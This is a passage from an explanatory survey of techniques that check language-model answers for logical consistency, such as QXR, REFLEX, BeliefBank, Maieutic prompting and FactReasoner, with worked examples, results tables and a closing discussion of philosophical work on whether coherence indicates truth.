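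To find a minimal conflict, QXR uses an older algorithm called QuickXplain. Suppose the three statements about the train come with a fourth, "The train is late", and the order is "platform 1 or 2", "late", "not platform 1", "not platform 2". The search works as follows:

1. The language model judges the full set inconsistent, so QuickXplain splits it into two halves.
2. It keeps the second half fixed and tests the claims in the first half. Without "platform 1 or 2", the other three claims are consistent, so this claim is part of the conflict. Without "late", the others still conflict, so "late" is not.
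3. It keeps "platform 1 or 2" fixed and tests the second half. Removing either remaining claim makes the set consistent, so both belong to the conflict.

QXR then deletes one of the three platform claims and keeps "The train is late". When it finds several conflicts that share a claim, it can resolve them all by deleting that claim. It uses a fast approximate method to keep the number of deletions small.

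This search needs fewer checks than comparing all pairs when conflicts are small. The number of checks per conflict grows with k × log N, where k is the number of claims in the conflict and N is the number in the whole set. Comparing every pair takes 435 checks for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. But each of QXR's checks is a call to a large language model, while ConCoRD uses a much smaller NLI model and checked about 11,000 pairs for an average animal or plant.

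He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of roughly 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. They compared it with a single prompt that asked the same language model to return the largest consistent subset. F1 here combines the share of retained claims that belong in the correct subset with the share of that subset the system kept. The table shows four of the seven language models they tested:

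| Language model | VitaminC, single prompt | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, single prompt | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.985 |

With a single prompt, models usually failed by deleting too many claims. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the claims it should have, compared with 96% when QXR used it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest single-prompt score on VitaminC, even though it did best on FEVER. The gap between the two datasets is surprisingly large for one model, so part of it may come from how the model handled the prompt on VitaminC.

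QXR wasn't always better than the single prompt. With Opus 4.6 on FEVER, it scored 0.025 lower. In a third test, He and colleagues used passages from RAMDocs, a dataset of conflicting search results. QXR had a higher F1 with four of the five language models, but with Sonnet 4.5 it scored 0.870 against 0.882 for the single prompt. It kept more of the good passages but also more of the bad ones.

These tests provide little evidence about conflicts that pairwise checks would miss. He and colleagues created every VitaminC conflict by adding a claim that contradicts one other claim, so a good pairwise system could in principle find them all. They didn't compare QXR with such a system because they considered it too resource-intensive at scale. The results show that a step-by-step search preserves more correct claims than a single prompt, but not that QXR would beat ConCoRD.

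QXR can find conflicts among any number of claims, which removes one source of missed relations. But it relies on the language model to judge whole sets of claims, so it can delete a claim unnecessarily if the model reports a false conflict, or stop too early if the model misses a real one.

QXR also cannot identify which claim in a conflict is false. It gives every claim the same weight, so in the train example it might delete a true statement and keep a false one. He et al. suggest giving claims different weights, which could come from a base model's probabilities. Even then, QXR would only delete an answer, whereas ConCoRD can replace it with another candidate.

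### Translating answers into logic

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, leave the search for conflicts to a solver. Their method applies to a "case file", a set of facts and rules that several questions share. For each question, a language model decides whether a statement follows from the case file (Entailed), conflicts with it (Contradicted) or is left open by it (Unknown). The method then has four steps:

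1. The language model translates its answer into logic. Entailed becomes the statement, Contradicted becomes its negation, and Unknown adds nothing.
2. A solver checks whether the case file and all the answers so far can be true together.
3. If they can't, the solver returns a group of answers that conflict.
4. The language model sees this group and proposes a correction. It first tries to change or weaken the latest answer, and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes Unknown.

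Suppose the case file states only that the train leaves from platform 1 or 2, and the language model answers Contradicted for both "It leaves from platform 1" and "It leaves from platform 2". The solver checks all the statements together, so it finds the three-way conflict that pairwise checks miss.

The correction may still be wrong. Both answers should be Unknown, because the case file doesn't say which platform it is. Changing only the second answer to Unknown or Entailed removes the conflict but leaves the first answer wrong, and Entailed leaves the second wrong too.

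Salla and colleagues built 390 case files about subjects such as scheduling and access rules, with five to eight questions for each. They measured set consistency, the share of question sets whose answers could all be true together with the case file. The results for DeepSeek-R1 were:

| Method | Accuracy | Set consistency | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
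| Written reasoning before each answer | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check, without repair | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check with repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

Set consistency rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy rose only from 0.80 to 0.85. Letting the model write out its reasoning also produced most of that accuracy gain, and the majority vote was slightly more accurate than the full method. The vote improved consistency only a little because it treated each question separately. The other four models in this test showed the same pattern, and their set consistency rose from 0.46–0.55 to 0.88–0.92.

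The large rise in consistency is partly built into the test, because the method accepts a correction only if it passes the same kind of solver check that defines the score. A system could also pass by answering Unknown more often, but Salla and colleagues report that the share of Unknown answers barely changed.

But that is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In a second test with DeepSeek-R1, the check without repair made another 30% of the question sets consistent. This version replaces conflicting answers with Unknown, so each of those sets should contain at least one new Unknown. With about five questions per set, the share of Unknown answers should have risen by about six percentage points, but it reportedly rose from 18% to 19%.

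The method finds conflicts of any size without relying on a language model's judgement of the whole set, but it adds translation errors, which can create false conflicts or hide real ones. Salla and colleagues checked a sample by hand and report that 91% to 95% of translations were correct, depending on the subject. These figures are approximate because the paper gives the sample size as 25 cases per subject in one place and 40 in another.

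Small error rates add up over a set of questions. If 93% of translations are correct and the errors are independent, about 30% of five-answer sets would contain at least one bad translation. Salla and colleagues say that every failed translation in the sample led the system to answer Unknown, so it lost an answer but didn't accept a false one.

The case file also needs a logical form, which the benchmark includes for every case but ordinary questions don't come with. Once both the case file and a question are in logical form, a solver can often work out the answer. Salla and colleagues used solvers this way to verify the correct labels. The language model's answer is then useful mainly where the translation is incomplete or the solver runs out of time.

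## What other systems combine generated answers with a logic check?

Any system that combines generated answers with a logic check needs a source of rules, a way to judge whether the rules hold, and a way to turn the result into answers. ConCoRD gets its rules from a separate NLI model and returns one answer per question. Other systems take the rules from people or have the base model write and judge them. Some return a probability for each claim instead of one best set of answers.

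### Comparing the options in a reading test

Pujari and Goldwasser (2019) combined a question-answering model, an NLI model and an optimiser three years before ConCoRD did, in *Using Natural Language Relations between Answer Choices for Machine Comprehension*. They tested the system mainly on MultiRC, in which each question about a passage has about five possible answers, several of which can be correct.

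The question-answering model labels each answer true or false, with a confidence score. The NLI model then compares the answers to the same question in pairs. Finally, an integer linear program chooses the labels that best fit both models' scores. An integer linear program maximises a weighted sum whose variables must be whole numbers, here 0 for false and 1 for true. Its rules are that if an answer is true, any answer it entails is true and any answer it contradicts is false. Weighted MaxSAT can express the same problem.

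One question was how the military benefits from the CIA. One correct answer was that the CIA knows what intelligence the military requires and can obtain it. Another correct answer, which is harder to match with the passage, was that such agencies pay close attention to the military's requirements. The first answer entails the second, so a system that accepts the first should also accept the second.

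An NLI model trained on a general dataset raised the share of questions with every answer labelled correctly from 18.15% to 19.41%. After Pujari and Goldwasser trained the NLI model further on pairs of MultiRC answers, the share reached 21.62%, which is about 33 more of the 953 test questions than without any check. People labelled every answer correctly on 56.56% of questions.

The NLI model often wrongly predicted entailment when two answers shared many words, and contradiction when one contained "not". ConCoRD avoids the second mistake in its yes/no task by writing every statement in positive form. It also differs in having the base model propose the answers instead of taking them from MultiRC, and in using both models without training them on the task.

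### A memory of earlier answers

The BeliefBank system by Kassner and colleagues used hand-collected rules and, unlike ConCoRD, kept a permanent record of its answers. It received questions in ten batches. After each batch, a MaxSAT solver re-evaluated every answer so far, so a new question could change an old answer.

BeliefBank could also add stored answers to a new question before asking it. The base model, Macaw, wrongly answered Yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but answered No when the question came with the statement that swallows are not fish. The system used its rules to choose three relevant stored answers. For example, answering No to "Is a poodle an animal?" would clash with the stored answers that a poodle is a dog and a mammal, so both would be good choices.

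After all ten batches, the results were:

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 0.693 | 0.725 |
| Random stored answers about the same animal or plant as context | 0.778 | 0.723 |
| Relevant stored answers as context | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Solver | 0.858 | 0.960 |
| Relevant stored answers and solver | 0.866 | 0.970 |

Random reminders raised F1 by 0.085 without making the answers more consistent, so they must have helped in some other way. Kassner and colleagues suggest that context may focus the model on important facts or settle an ambiguity. For example, "a swallow has wings" shows that the question is about the bird. Context added little once the solver was running.

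The solver became more useful as the record grew. Its F1 rose from 0.723 after the first batch to 0.858 after the tenth, while Macaw's stayed at about 0.69. Errors in the record could spread. When the context included the false answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. In another test, Kassner and colleagues asked every question again with Macaw's uncorrected answers as context, and F1 reached only 0.745.

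A permanent record also lets people correct mistakes early. In a brief trial, a person fixed all the wrong answers (about six on average) after the first batch. This raised the final F1 and consistency by about 0.02 each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

### Reasons for and against an answer

If a user asks only one question, ConCoRD and BeliefBank have no other answers to compare it with. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, had the base model generate the related statements itself. They named the method after Socrates' practice of questioning people until contradictions in their views emerged. It decides whether a single statement is true:

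1. The base model writes reasons why the statement is true and reasons why it is false.
2. The model judges each reason and its negation. If it accepts one and rejects the other, the reason passes. If it accepts or rejects both, it writes reasons for and against that reason.
3. Software removes any branch that ends in a reason that fails this test.
4. An NLI model labels the relations between the remaining statements, and the RC2 solver decides which statements are true.

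For example, the base model rejected the statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars" on the grounds that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. If the model firmly accepts this reason and the NLI model finds that it contradicts the statement, the contradiction counts toward the solver rejecting the statement.

The weight of a reason depends on how differently the model treats the reason and its negation. If the model gives probability p to the reason being true and q to its negation being true, the weight is

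(p − q) ÷ (p + q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the weight is 0.8. With q = 0.4, it falls to 0.38, because the model assigns the negation a higher probability. Unlike in ConCoRD, every relation from the NLI model has a weight of 1, which worked better than weighting relations by the NLI model's confidence.

Jung and colleagues tested the method with an early version of GPT-3 on three sets of true/false questions that require general knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent on development questions, where guessing would score about 50:

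| Dataset | Direct answer | Majority vote over 20 explanations | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| CREAK | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 |

They also used these questions to choose settings, but accuracy on separate test questions was similar, at 75.0%, 68.3% and 85.3%. Without the second level of reasons, accuracy on Com2Sense dropped sharply to 61.3%, about the same as the majority vote.

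### Choosing the answer with the best proof

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, also had a model write reasons, but chose between answers without a solver. They trained one 11-billion-parameter model, T5-11B, to write premises that would entail a statement, judge whether a statement is true, and judge whether the premises entail it.

Entailer scores a proof by multiplying the model's scores for the premises and the entailment. For example, the model had little confidence either way on whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but high confidence that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. If it gave 0.6 to the original statement, 0.98 and 0.97 to the premises and 0.95 to the entailment (invented figures), the proof would score 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.90. Since this is higher than 0.6, Entailer would keep the proof. It then tries to prove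 each premise in the same way, stopping when further reasons no longer raise the score, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

The proofs didn't make the answers noticeably more accurate. On OBQA, a set of science questions, Entailer and the model's direct answers both scored 75.2%. On QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another, Entailer scored 75.4% and the direct answers 74.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

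Entailer's main benefit was that people could follow its reasoning. Annotators compared its proofs with Macaw's explanations for 100 correct answers and judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of the proofs and 34% of the explanations.

Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 OBQA questions that the model answered correctly on its own but Entailer got wrong. The reasoning was faulty in 47% of these cases, a premise was false in 33%, and the question itself was the problem in 20%. One false premise was that plants grow closer together to conserve water as it becomes scarce. Since Entailer and the model alone were about equally accurate, Entailer must have corrected roughly as many of the model's answers as it made wrong.

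ConCoRD weighs all the relations between answers, while Entailer scores each answer by its single best proof. If the model accepts two contradictory statements, Entailer cannot resolve the conflict.

### REFLEX

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, added a solver to Entailer's reasons. Their system, REFLEX, uses Entailer's T5-11B model without further training. The same model therefore writes the reasons, judges whether each is true, and judges whether they entail the conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, REFLEX works as follows:

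1. A converter rewrites each possible answer as a statement.
2. The model writes reasons for each statement, then reasons for those reasons, up to five levels deep.
3. A small model writes the negation of every statement, and the system adds a rule that exactly one of the pair is true. T5-11B writes reasons for the negations too.
4. The system adds a hard rule that at least one answer is true and a weighted rule against accepting more than one.
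5. RC2 finds the cheapest way to resolve the conflicts, either by flipping statements or by breaking rules.

These graphs are large. The paper's main text gives an average of over 350 statements per question, and an appendix gives a typical size of about 600.

In one example, the question is what happens when ice is heated, and the correct answer is that it leaves a puddle. The model rejected this answer, but it accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two statements together entail the answer. It also rejected the negation, that heating ice will not leave a puddle. Suppose that flipping the answer costs 0.3, flipping its negation 0.7, flipping "heating ice melts it" 0.9, and flipping "melting results in a puddle" 0.8. Breaking the entailment costs 0.7 and breaking the rule about negations 1.1. (Only the last figure is from the paper.) Leaving aside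 the other possible answers, the main options are:

| Change | Cost of flips | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 + 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Accept that heating ice leaves a puddle | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Accept that heating ice will not leave a puddle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reject that heating ice melts it | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reject that melting results in a puddle | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

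Accepting the correct answer is the cheapest option because it resolves both conflicts at once.

REFLEX converts the model's confidence c into a penalty of e^(9(c − 1)) for statements and 1.02 × e^(36(c − 1)) for entailments. The penalty for flipping a statement is 0.91 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.41 at 0.90. For entailments, the penalties at the same confidences are 0.71 and 0.03. An entailment therefore has almost no effect unless the model's confidence in it is close to 1, so the rescaling works much like ConCoRD's threshold λ.

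Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows consistency scores and accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

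The answers became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. About two more answers were correct on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8% on the EntailmentBank questions used for tuning, but most of that gain disappeared on the test questions.

Part of the rise in REFLEX's consistency score comes from how it is measured, because the score counts violations of the same rules that the solver is designed to satisfy. Those rules come from REFLEX's own graph, whereas BeliefBank's score at least used rules that people had checked.

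Much of the improvement came from comparing statements with their negations. On the tuning questions, consistency was 87.5% for the model alone and 96.1% with REFLEX. When Kassner and colleagues left out one type of rule at a time, consistency fell to 90.4% without the rules about negations, 93.8% without the entailments, and 95.8% without the rules about choosing one answer.

They also examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX answered incorrectly:

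| Cause | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30% | REFLEX answered that a person can't survive the loss of a lung, because it had no rule that one lung is enough. |
| False statement accepted | 30% | The model firmly accepted that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. |
| False rule | 10% | From "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", the model concluded that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. |
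| Unexpected reading | 10% | REFLEX rejected mountain glaciers as a source that could always provide fresh water, because glaciers won't always exist. |
| Several valid answers | 10% | Both oxygen and water can fill a beach ball. |

These shares are rough. They add up to 90%, although the paper describes their total as above 100% because an error can have more than one cause.

In the river delta case, the model had correctly rejected the statement that river deltas can always provide fresh water. But it was so confident in the two false premises that the solver reversed this judgement to fit them.

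Unlike ConCoRD, REFLEX can use rules with several premises and add background facts that none of the answers mention. In the sparrow example, it could write "birds have feet" as a separate statement. REFLEX also returns the statements that support its answer, so a user can see where a mistake came from.

### Adding retrieved passages

The reasons in REFLEX all come from the base model, so they can't correct a false statement that fits everything else the model accepts. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead uses retrieved passages to check long answers, such as a biography. A language model splits the answer into short claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense on its own. The system then searches a source such as Wikipedia for relevant passages and places the claims and passages in a factor graph.

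In FactReasoner, a relation model, either an NLI model or a large language model, predicts whether each passage entails or contradicts each claim. One version also compares the passages with each other. It doesn't compare the claims with each other, so it can detect a conflict between two claims only through the passages.

Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, however confident the base model was. This resembles setting β to 0 in ConCoRD. Each passage starts at 0.99, or lower if the source is less reliable, whereas ConCoRD treats its context statements as certain.

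When the relation model gives a relation probability p, FactReasoner multiplies a combination's score by p if it respects the relation and by 1 − p if it breaks it. ConCoRD uses 1 and 1 − p instead. The two methods are almost the same for confident relations. At p = 0.9, breaking the relation divides the score by 9 in FactReasoner and by 10 in ConCoRD. At p = 0.5, breaking the relation makes no difference in FactReasoner but still halves the score in ConCoRD, unless the threshold has removed the relation.

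FactReasoner computes the probability that a claim is true, rather than looking for the single best combination of truth values. It adds up the scores of all combinations in which the claim is true and divides by the total for all combinations. For large graphs, it uses an approximate algorithm.

In the paper's example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages were certain, the claim would score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for being true and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for being false, which gives it a probability of 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. Allowing for the 1% chance that each passage is false raises this to 0.32.

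Marinescu and colleagues then add a third passage that contradicts the second but has no bearing on the claim. This third passage makes the second less credible, which raises the probability of the claim to 0.59. A MaxSAT solver would have returned only "false" in the first case, without showing that new evidence could easily change the result.

### Rewriting the answer

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner to correct answers as well as assess them. FactCorrector gives a language model the original answer, the claims with a probability of 0.5 or less, and the passages connected to the false ones. The model rewrites the answer, FactReasoner scores the new version, and the process repeats until enough claims have support or the score stops improving. Unlike ConCoRD, FactCorrector isn't limited to a fixed list of candidate answers, because the model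 writes new text.

In one example, FactReasoner judged two of an answer's five claims true, two false and one unverified. The rewritten answer dropped the unverified claim and contained only one error, and the share of supported claims rose from 0.42 to 0.93.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the system on 200 answers to questions from the online forum Reddit. Their dataset combines popular answers from users with answers that a language model had deliberately made false. They compared FactCorrector with simply asking the same language model to correct the answer from its own knowledge. The table shows the average share of supported claims:

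| Language model | Original answer | Corrected from own knowledge | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector clearly beat the simple request only with GPT-OSS-120B. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the simple request did well because the models may have seen similar Reddit content in training. The test favours FactCorrector, because FactCorrector keeps a rewrite only if FactReasoner gives it a higher score, and FactReasoner also calculated the test scores with the same language model.

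The results of a small human evaluation were less positive. In 30 corrected answers, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers had 2.3 wrong and 4.4 correct claims on average, so it fixed about 1.6 wrong claims per answer and lost about 1.2 correct ones. Some of the lost claims may have been left out, which does less harm than replacing them with false ones.

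FactCorrector also changed some claims that needed no correction. In another test, it received 100 true claims, along with passages for and against each one. A language model judged that the meaning stayed the same for 87% of the claims when FactCorrector used Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama.

### Should the base model check itself?

The systems differ in their sources of rules, in what judges those rules, and in what they return:

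| System | Source of the rules | Judge of the rules | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConCoRD | Comparisons between answers | Separate NLI model | One answer per question |
| Pujari and Goldwasser | Comparisons between answers | Separate NLI model | True or false for each answer |
| BeliefBank | People | People | True or false for each stored statement |
| Maieutic prompting | The base model's reasons | Separate NLI model | True or false for the question and its reasons |
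| Entailer | The base model's reasons | The base model | The answer with the best proof |
| REFLEX | The base model's reasons and negations | The base model | An answer with supporting statements |
| FactReasoner | Comparisons with retrieved passages | NLI model or language model | A probability for each claim |

A separate checker may make different mistakes from the base model, so it could catch errors the base model misses. Suppose two models each accept one in five false statements. If their errors are independent, both accept only one in 25. If the checker is the base model answering the same question again, one in five still gets through. Real pairs of models probably fall between these extremes, since they learn from similar text and may share misconceptions.

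Self-checking can still find errors if the model is asked a different question. REFLEX found many conflicts by asking a model about both a statement and its negation, which shows that one model's answers to related questions can provide some independent evidence. But comparing these answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as the one about river deltas.

The most direct comparison comes from maieutic prompting. Jung and colleagues replaced the NLI model with a measure based on the base model, which was how much its likelihood of writing a reason changed when it was told the answer was True rather than False. Accuracy on Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 65.6%, or about 28 fewer correct answers out of 402.

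This result favours a separate checker, but the comparison has weaknesses. The NLI model compared every pair of statements, while the replacement covered only each reason and the statement it was written for, so some of the difference may come from the number of relations. Jung and colleagues also didn't prompt GPT-3 to judge directly whether one statement entailed another, which REFLEX does with its model. The result comes from one dataset and a 2022 language model, so it is limited evidence of how well newer models check themselves.

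Which design works better can depend on the knowledge a subject requires. A large base model may have learned facts that a small NLI model lacks, and it can generate them as reasons, as Entailer did with the suit of armor. An NLI model may also need training on the kind of text it will judge. In Pujari and Goldwasser's reading test, most of the gain appeared only after they trained the NLI model on answers from that test. Retrieved passages reduce the checker's need for its own knowledge, because it can compare a claim with the text.

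A separate NLI model is a second system to run and tune, but each check takes little compute. For an average animal or plant in ConCoRD's yes/no task, comparing every pair of statements in both orders takes about 148 comparisons per question. REFLEX builds a graph of about 600 statements for each question, and each step takes its much larger model about two seconds. A question takes about 10 seconds when as many steps as possible run in parallel, and several minutes or more when they run one at a time. Entailer takes about six minutes per question. FactCorrector checks every claim against every passage, so 20 claims and 60 passages would need 1,200 language model calls for each round of correction.

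Most of REFLEX's computation goes into writing and judging statements, since the solver takes less than a millisecond. A system could reduce this computation by using the large model to write a few reasons and a small NLI model to judge how they relate. Maieutic prompting does this with at most 18 generated statements per question, and it was more accurate with the NLI model than without it.

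## Does making answers more coherent make them more truthful?

A coherence check resolves a contradiction between two answers by changing one of them. This makes the answers more truthful on average only if it changes false answers more often than true ones.

### Rejecting the less probable answer

Suppose a base model accepts two statements, with a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The probabilities are calibrated, and the model's errors on the two statements are independent. The relation model then finds that the statements contradict each other, which rules out one of the four possibilities:

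| Possibility | Probability before | Probability given the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.54 | 0 |
| Only the first true | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Only the second true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Neither true | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The probabilities of the three remaining possibilities total 0.46, so dividing each probability by 0.46 makes them add up to 1. Both statements become less likely, but the second statement's probability falls much further, from 0.6 to 0.13. Accepting both statements gives 0.78 + 0.13 = 0.91 correct verdicts on average, while accepting the first and rejecting the second gives 0.78 + 0.87 = 1.65.

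ConCoRD calculates its scores for yes/no questions in the same way. When both exponents are 1 and the contradiction is certain, the scores are 9 for keeping only the first statement, 1.5 for keeping only the second and 1 for rejecting both. Dividing each score by the total, 11.5, gives the probabilities in the last column.

Even without assuming independence, rejecting the less probable of two contradictory statements never lowers the average number of correct verdicts. Rejecting a statement adds a correct verdict if it is false and loses one if it is true. If q is the probability that it is true, given the contradiction, the average gain is 1 − 2q, which is 0.74 for the second statement here. The probabilities of two contradictory statements can't add up to more than 1, so q is at most 0.5 for the less probable one and the average gain can't be negative.

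But q is a probability that already accounts for the contradiction, unlike the base model's 0.9 and 0.6. Those add up to 1.5, so they can't both be right for statements that exclude each other. A model can be calibrated over all its answers and still be overconfident about the ones that conflict. The check helps only if the answers it rejects in those conflicts are false more than half the time.

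The relation model may also have reported the contradiction by mistake. If the statements don't really conflict, the second is still true with a probability of 0.6, and rejecting it loses 0.2 correct verdicts on average. If they do conflict, rejecting it gains 0.74, so rejection improves accuracy on average if more than about 21% of such reported contradictions are real. If the base model had given the statements probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, this threshold would be 68%, so the relation model has to be more reliable when the base model is more confident.

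### A confident error

The same method does harm when the base model is confident in a wrong answer. In the Kabul example, the base model slightly preferred Tbilisi as the capital of Afghanistan and strongly preferred it for Georgia. Suppose instead that it gives Tbilisi 0.95 and Kabul 0.05 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.6 and Atlanta 0.4 for Georgia. The contradiction between the two Tbilisi answers still has a probability of 0.9, and both exponents are 1:

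| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 19 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 2.85 | 1 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.053 × 1.5 = 0.08 | 2 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 19 × 0.67 = 12.67 | 0 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.053 × 0.67 = 0.04 | 1 |

ConCoRD removes the contradiction between the two answers by keeping the wrong one for Afghanistan and replacing the correct one for Georgia, so both answers are now false.

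A calibrated base model would rarely cause this. If its errors were also independent, then with these figures and a real contradiction, Tbilisi and Atlanta would be the right combination in 88% of cases, and Kabul and Tbilisi in only 7%. But if the base model is often 95% sure of false answers, the solver will repeatedly change correct answers to fit them.

### When a coherence check helps

A coherence check can be expected to make answers more truthful when four conditions roughly hold:

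- The base model's confidence is calibrated well enough that, when answers conflict, the less confident ones are usually false.
- The base model's errors on related answers don't come from a shared mistake.
- The relations are correct.
- The candidates include a true alternative to each false answer.

Shared mistakes can mislead the solver even when the relations are correct. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "a bat is a mammal", 0.7 to "a bat is a bird" and 0.7 to "a bat has feathers". The first statement contradicts each of the other two. If the errors are independent, the probability that a bat is a mammal drops to 0.26. But both false statements may have high probabilities because of the same error, classifying bats as birds. If those two statements are always true or false together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability of "mammal" is 0.55. ConCoRD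 multiplies the odds as if the errors were independent, so it would reject the correct answer.

One answer to a yes/no question is always true, but the candidate answers to other questions may all be false. If the candidates for the capital of Afghanistan were Tbilisi and Tashkent, ConCoRD could resolve the conflict by choosing Tashkent, which is also wrong.

These conditions fit the results of earlier systems. ConCoRD's largest gains came on yes/no questions, where the base model was already mostly right. In REFLEX, the same model wrote the reasons and judged them, so it could easily make the same errors in both, and accuracy hardly changed as consistency rose. Macaw-Large was more consistent but less accurate with hand-collected rules than with the relation model.

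### What philosophers have proved

Philosophers have similarly asked whether witnesses' reports are more likely to be true when they fit together. Erik Olsson, who proved some of the main results, covers this debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Agreement between independent witnesses can strengthen the evidence only if each report provides some evidence on its own, as Olsson proved in 2002. Suppose John is one of ten equally likely suspects, and a witness names him half the time if he is guilty and one time in twenty if he isn't. One such report raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 53%, and a second independent report raises it to 92%. If the witnesses pick names at random, the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree.

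"Independent" here means that, given the truth about John, one report doesn't make the other more or less likely. Michael Huemer published an early version of the result in 1997 but later rejected both this definition of independence and the usual definition of a worthless report. Other philosophers doubt that probability theory is the right framework. Olsson replies that the standard definitions are natural and widely used, and that giving them up has drawbacks. For language models, independence is the harder condition to meet, because answers from one model resemble several statements by one witness.

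Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of statements more coherent can make it less likely that they are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bird called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains the conflict and makes the set more coherent, but all three statements can't be more likely to be true together than the first two alone.

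Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison ignores the evidence from the reports themselves. In an invented example, a zoo's 100 animals are 45 flying birds, 9 penguins, 1 ostrich and 45 mammals that can't fly. Three people each report a different one of the statements about Tweety, and each is four times more likely to make the report if it is true than if it is false. Before any reports, the chance that the first two statements are true is 10%, and the chance that all three are true is 9%. After the first two are reported, the chance that both are true is 31%. After the third report, which adds evidence as well as another claim, the chance that all three are true is 61%.

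Later results don't depend on Klein and Warfield's comparison. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared sets of three statements from independent witnesses who were all equally reliable. They showed that which set is more likely to be true can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. These invented figures give the probability of each possibility before anyone has reported anything:

| Possibility | Set 1 | Set 2 |
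|---|---|---|
| All three statements true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Suppose a witness is a tenth as likely to assert a false statement as a true one. Each false statement in a row multiplies that row's probability by 0.1. The chance that all three statements are true becomes 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.0006), or 61%, for Set 1 and 65% for Set 2. If the witnesses are instead half as likely to assert a false statement as a true one, the chances are 17% for Set 1 and 15% for Set 2, so the order reverses. A measure of coherence that depends only on the statements ranks the two sets the same way in both cases, so its ranking must be wrong in one of them.

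Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005 for two witnesses who say the same thing and may or may not be reliable. He showed that if a measure of coherence varies at all with the probability of what they say, there are cases where the more coherent reports are less likely to be true. Both theorems assume that the witnesses are independent and that each report carries some weight, and these assumptions should favour coherence.

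In the comparison, Bovens and Hartmann fix the starting probability that all the statements are true, whereas Olsson lets it vary. Igor Douven, Wouter Meijs and others have challenged these choices. Olsson warns that fixing more and more conditions could make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

Other replies accept the theorems but limit their importance. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of statements was usually also the more probable. William Roche proved that assuming a set is coherent raises the probability that any one of its statements is true, though perhaps only slightly.

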